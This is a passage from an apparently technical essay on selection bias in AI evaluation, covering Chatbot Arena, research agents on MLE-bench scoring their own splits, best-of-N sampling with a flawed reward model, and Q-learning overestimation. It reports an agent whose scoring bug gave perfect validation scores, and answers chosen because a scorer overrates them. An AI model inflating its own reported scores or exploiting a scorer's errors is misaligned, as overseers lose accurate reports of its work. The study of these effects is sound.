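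New votes would not remove an advantage gained by training on Chatbot Arena's own questions. Singh and colleagues found that a model trained with a large share of Chatbot Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a related benchmark, up from 23.5% without that data. LMArena replied that this benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to the site. Any such advantage would be real on Chatbot Arena, but it might not carry over to other uses.

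### Agents that run their own experiments

An AI research agent writes code to train a model, scores the model on validation data, and uses the result to decide what to try next. It may do this hundreds of times before submitting the model with the best score. MLE-bench tests such agents on past Kaggle competitions, where the final ranking depends on test data that the agent cannot see.

In earlier experiments on MLE-bench, agents' medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had picked their final submission by its test score. This gap measures regret, the difference between the submission an agent chose and the best one it had already produced. It is probably somewhat too high, because the best test score is also partly due to luck.

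In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause with an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. They ran it three times on each of 30 competitions, for 72 hours per run. In one version, the agent chose how to divide the data and reported its own scores. In the other, a separate program scored every model on the same hidden tenth of the data and used another hidden tenth only for the final choice. The table gives the agent's average percentile among the human competitors.

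| Scoring | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| By the agent, on its own splits | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| By a separate program, on fixed hidden data | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With its own scores, the agent gained nothing from two more days of work. With fixed hidden data it kept improving, even though it had a fifth less data for training. (The text of the paper gives the benefit as 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than these averages imply.)

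Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from "evaluation noise", not overfitting. Their main evidence is that choosing the final model with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it with the untouched tenth. But picking a model because it had a lucky split is also selection bias. When each model has its own split, its score has its own error, as when each configuration of the language model answered separate questions. With a fixed split, the scores have similar errors, which mostly cancel when the agent compares the models.

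Some errors were not random: in one case, a bug in the agent's scoring code gave a perfect validation score whatever the data, and no correctly scored model could beat it afterwards. The new procedure fixed the split, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agent at the same time, so the experiment does not show how much each change helped. The chosen models still fell about four percentile points short of those selected by test score. The study reports the quality of the chosen models but not how far their validation scores exceeded their test scores.

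*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies that second quantity, the difference between the validation result an agent reports and its model's true performance, and relates it to compression. The union bound suggests why compression could matter. Suppose an agent runs 100 experiments and learns only whether each new model beats the best so far. At most $2^{100}$ sequences of answers are possible, so the validation data can lead the agent to at most $2^{100}$ final models. With 10,000 validation samples and 95% confidence, the deduction for the final model is 6.0 percentage points. If the agent must stop after five improvements, only about 79 million sequences are possible, and the deduction falls to 3.3 points.

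### Picking one answer out of N

Developers can also apply selection each time a model is used. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers to the same question and a scoring model picks the one it rates highest. This procedure is a policy that chooses an action (the answer) in every situation (the question).

Random and systematic errors in the scores have different effects as $N$ grows. If the errors are independent and normal, the leaderboard formula applies, with $\tau$ as the spread in the answers' true quality. The chosen answer's score then becomes more inflated as $N$ grows, but its true quality still rises. If the scoring model consistently overrates some kind of bad answer, a larger $N$ makes such an answer more likely to be chosen.

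Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) constructed an example of the second problem in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. A model gives one of 16 ordinary answers 96% of the time, with success rates from 0.55 to 0.85. The other 4% of the time it gives one of eight bad answers, with success rates from 0.05 to 0.25. An ordinary answer's score is its true success rate, but a bad answer's score is 0.65 too high. These probabilities determine the results for any $N$.

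| Answers sampled, $N$ | How often a bad answer wins | Average score of the winner | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.89 | 0.29 |

Sampling eight answers instead of one helps because the scoring model usually picks a better ordinary answer. But two of the bad answers have average scores of 0.87 and 0.90, above the best ordinary answer's 0.85. A sample of 256 answers usually contains at least one of them, which the model then picks. The score keeps rising while the success rate collapses, and the gap reaches 0.60. Scoring new answers with the same model would give the same inflated figure.

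The remedy is to use some observed rewards, such as whether users found the answer correct. Inverse propensity weighting would normally require the probability that the language model writes each complete answer, which many commercial models do not reveal. Schweisthal and colleagues show that the ranking is enough. Suppose a fraction $F$ of the model's answers to a question score below the answer in the log, and there are no ties. That answer wins if the other $N-1$ all score lower, so best-of-$N$ sampling makes it

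$$w=N F^{N-1}$$

times as likely as before. The analyst can estimate $F$ by sampling more answers and scoring them, without finding out whether they are correct. For $N=8$, an answer that beats 90% of the others has a weight of 3.8, and an average one has a weight of 0.06.

For $N=256$, almost all the weight falls on the top 1% or 2% of answers. The average squared weight $w^2$ is $N^2/(2N-1)$, so the effective sample size is roughly $2/N$ times the number of records. For 3,973 records, this formula gives 31, and the measured effective sample size was about 25.

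Schweisthal and colleagues compared model-based, weighted and doubly robust estimates on GSM8K, using the records of three small language models and two scoring models. At $N=256$, the model-based estimate had a bias of 1 to 10 percentage points, depending on the models. The other two were within about 1 point of the true value on average, but their 95% intervals were wide: 63 to 74 points for the weighted estimate and 13 to 36 points for the doubly robust one. The doubly robust intervals were still somewhat too narrow, since they contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time.

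Whether using 256 answers lowered accuracy depended mainly on the scoring model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with taking a single answer.

| Language model | Scored by OASST | Scored by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

A developer can use the estimates to choose $N$, but this is another selection from noisy scores. Saito and Nomura reported a similar problem in 2024 for policies learned from logged data. Tuning a learning method's settings with an unbiased estimate of reward can select settings whose reward is greatly overestimated.

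For Qwen with the OASST scores, the best of the nine values of $N$ tested was 1, a single answer. Schweisthal and colleagues tried several ways to choose $N$, in 100 repetitions with different logged answers.

| How the developer chooses $N$ | Average change in accuracy | Repetitions with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 256 | −1.50 | 100% |
| Highest model-based estimate | −0.28 | 100% |
| Highest doubly robust estimate | −0.82 | 73% |
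| Highest doubly robust floor on the improvement | −0.19 | 14% |

The last method applies the cautious rule from *Policy Learning with Confidence* to the improvement over a single answer, and takes one answer if no floor is above zero. It avoided most of the losses, though more than the intended 5% remained because the intervals were too narrow. It also missed some of the benefit when more answers helped. With the Skywork scores, Qwen gained 2.2 points under this rule, compared with 2.9 points when the developer chose the highest doubly robust estimate.

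In all six combinations, choosing $N$ by the model-based estimate gave higher average accuracy than choosing it by the doubly robust one. The model-based estimate had very little noise, and its bias was almost the same for every $N$, so the bias mostly cancelled when values of $N$ were compared. Choosing by the model-based estimate will not always work this well. In a version of the constructed example whose reward model also overrated the bad answers by 0.6, it lowered the success rate in every repetition, by 0.38 on average.

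### When each estimate depends on later choices

Reinforcement learning adds a complication, because an action affects which situations come next. Q-learning, an algorithm from around 1990, stores an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $x$ and acting well afterwards. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching situation $x'$, it moves the estimate toward

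$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(x',a'),$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The maximum uses the same estimates to pick the next action and to value it, so it is too high on average. The algorithm then stores the overestimate as part of the value of the earlier action, and passes it back again when it updates the situation before that.

A simple calculation shows how the errors build up. Suppose every reward is zero and each situation offers three actions, as in Smith and Winkler's example of three worthless options. Suppose also that the stored values are too high by $B$ on average, and that they have additional independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, which never shrink. The highest of the three stored values then averages $B+0.85$. The updates leave the average unchanged when

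$$B=\gamma(B+0.85),\qquad\text{so}\qquad B=\frac{0.85\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The true values are all zero, but the stored values average 7.6 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 84 for $\gamma=0.99$. In a small problem with enough data, the errors shrink and Q-learning finds the right values. They persist more when a neural network supplies the estimates. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) cites work from 1993 showing that overestimation can make the algorithm fail completely.

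Van Hasselt's double Q-learning, from 2010, keeps two sets of estimates, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, based on different experiences. When it updates $Q_A$, it picks the next action with $Q_A$ but values that action with $Q_B$:

$$r+\gamma\,Q_B\big(x',\arg\max_{a'}Q_A(x',a')\big).$$

Double Q-learning updates $Q_A$ by choosing an action with $Q_A$ and scoring it with $Q_B$, and it swaps these roles to update $Q_B$. This applies the held-out principle at every step. If the errors in $Q_B$ are independent of the choice, they average zero for the chosen action. The score then underestimates the best action's value by the regret, as with cross-validation. The separation is imperfect because each set of estimates helps to train the other.

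Later methods aim for something between the two. Suppose three actions have estimates of 1.0, 0.8 and −2.0, each with a standard error of 0.5. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest, 1.0.

- The weighted estimator, from 2016, averages all three, weighted by each action's estimated probability of having the highest score. The weights are 0.61, 0.39 and almost zero, and the result is 0.92.
- Maxmin Q-learning, from 2020, keeps several estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest for each action, and then picks the highest of those. More estimates per action lower the result, but when they share a fixed set of samples, each one rests on less data.
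- Waltz and Okhrin test whether each action is significantly worse than the apparent best, and average those that are not. At the 5% level they drop the third action, and the result is 0.90. At the 50% level their method is the same as ordinary Q-learning.

Removing the bias does not always improve the policy. If all the actions in a situation are overvalued by the same amount, the program still picks the right one. Overestimates can even help a program that is still learning, because it tries the actions it overrates and finds out what they are worth. How strongly to correct the bias therefore depends on the problem. Waltz and Okhrin also describe a version that adjusts the significance level during training. It periodically follows the current policy for a few steps and compares the rewards with the values it had predicted.
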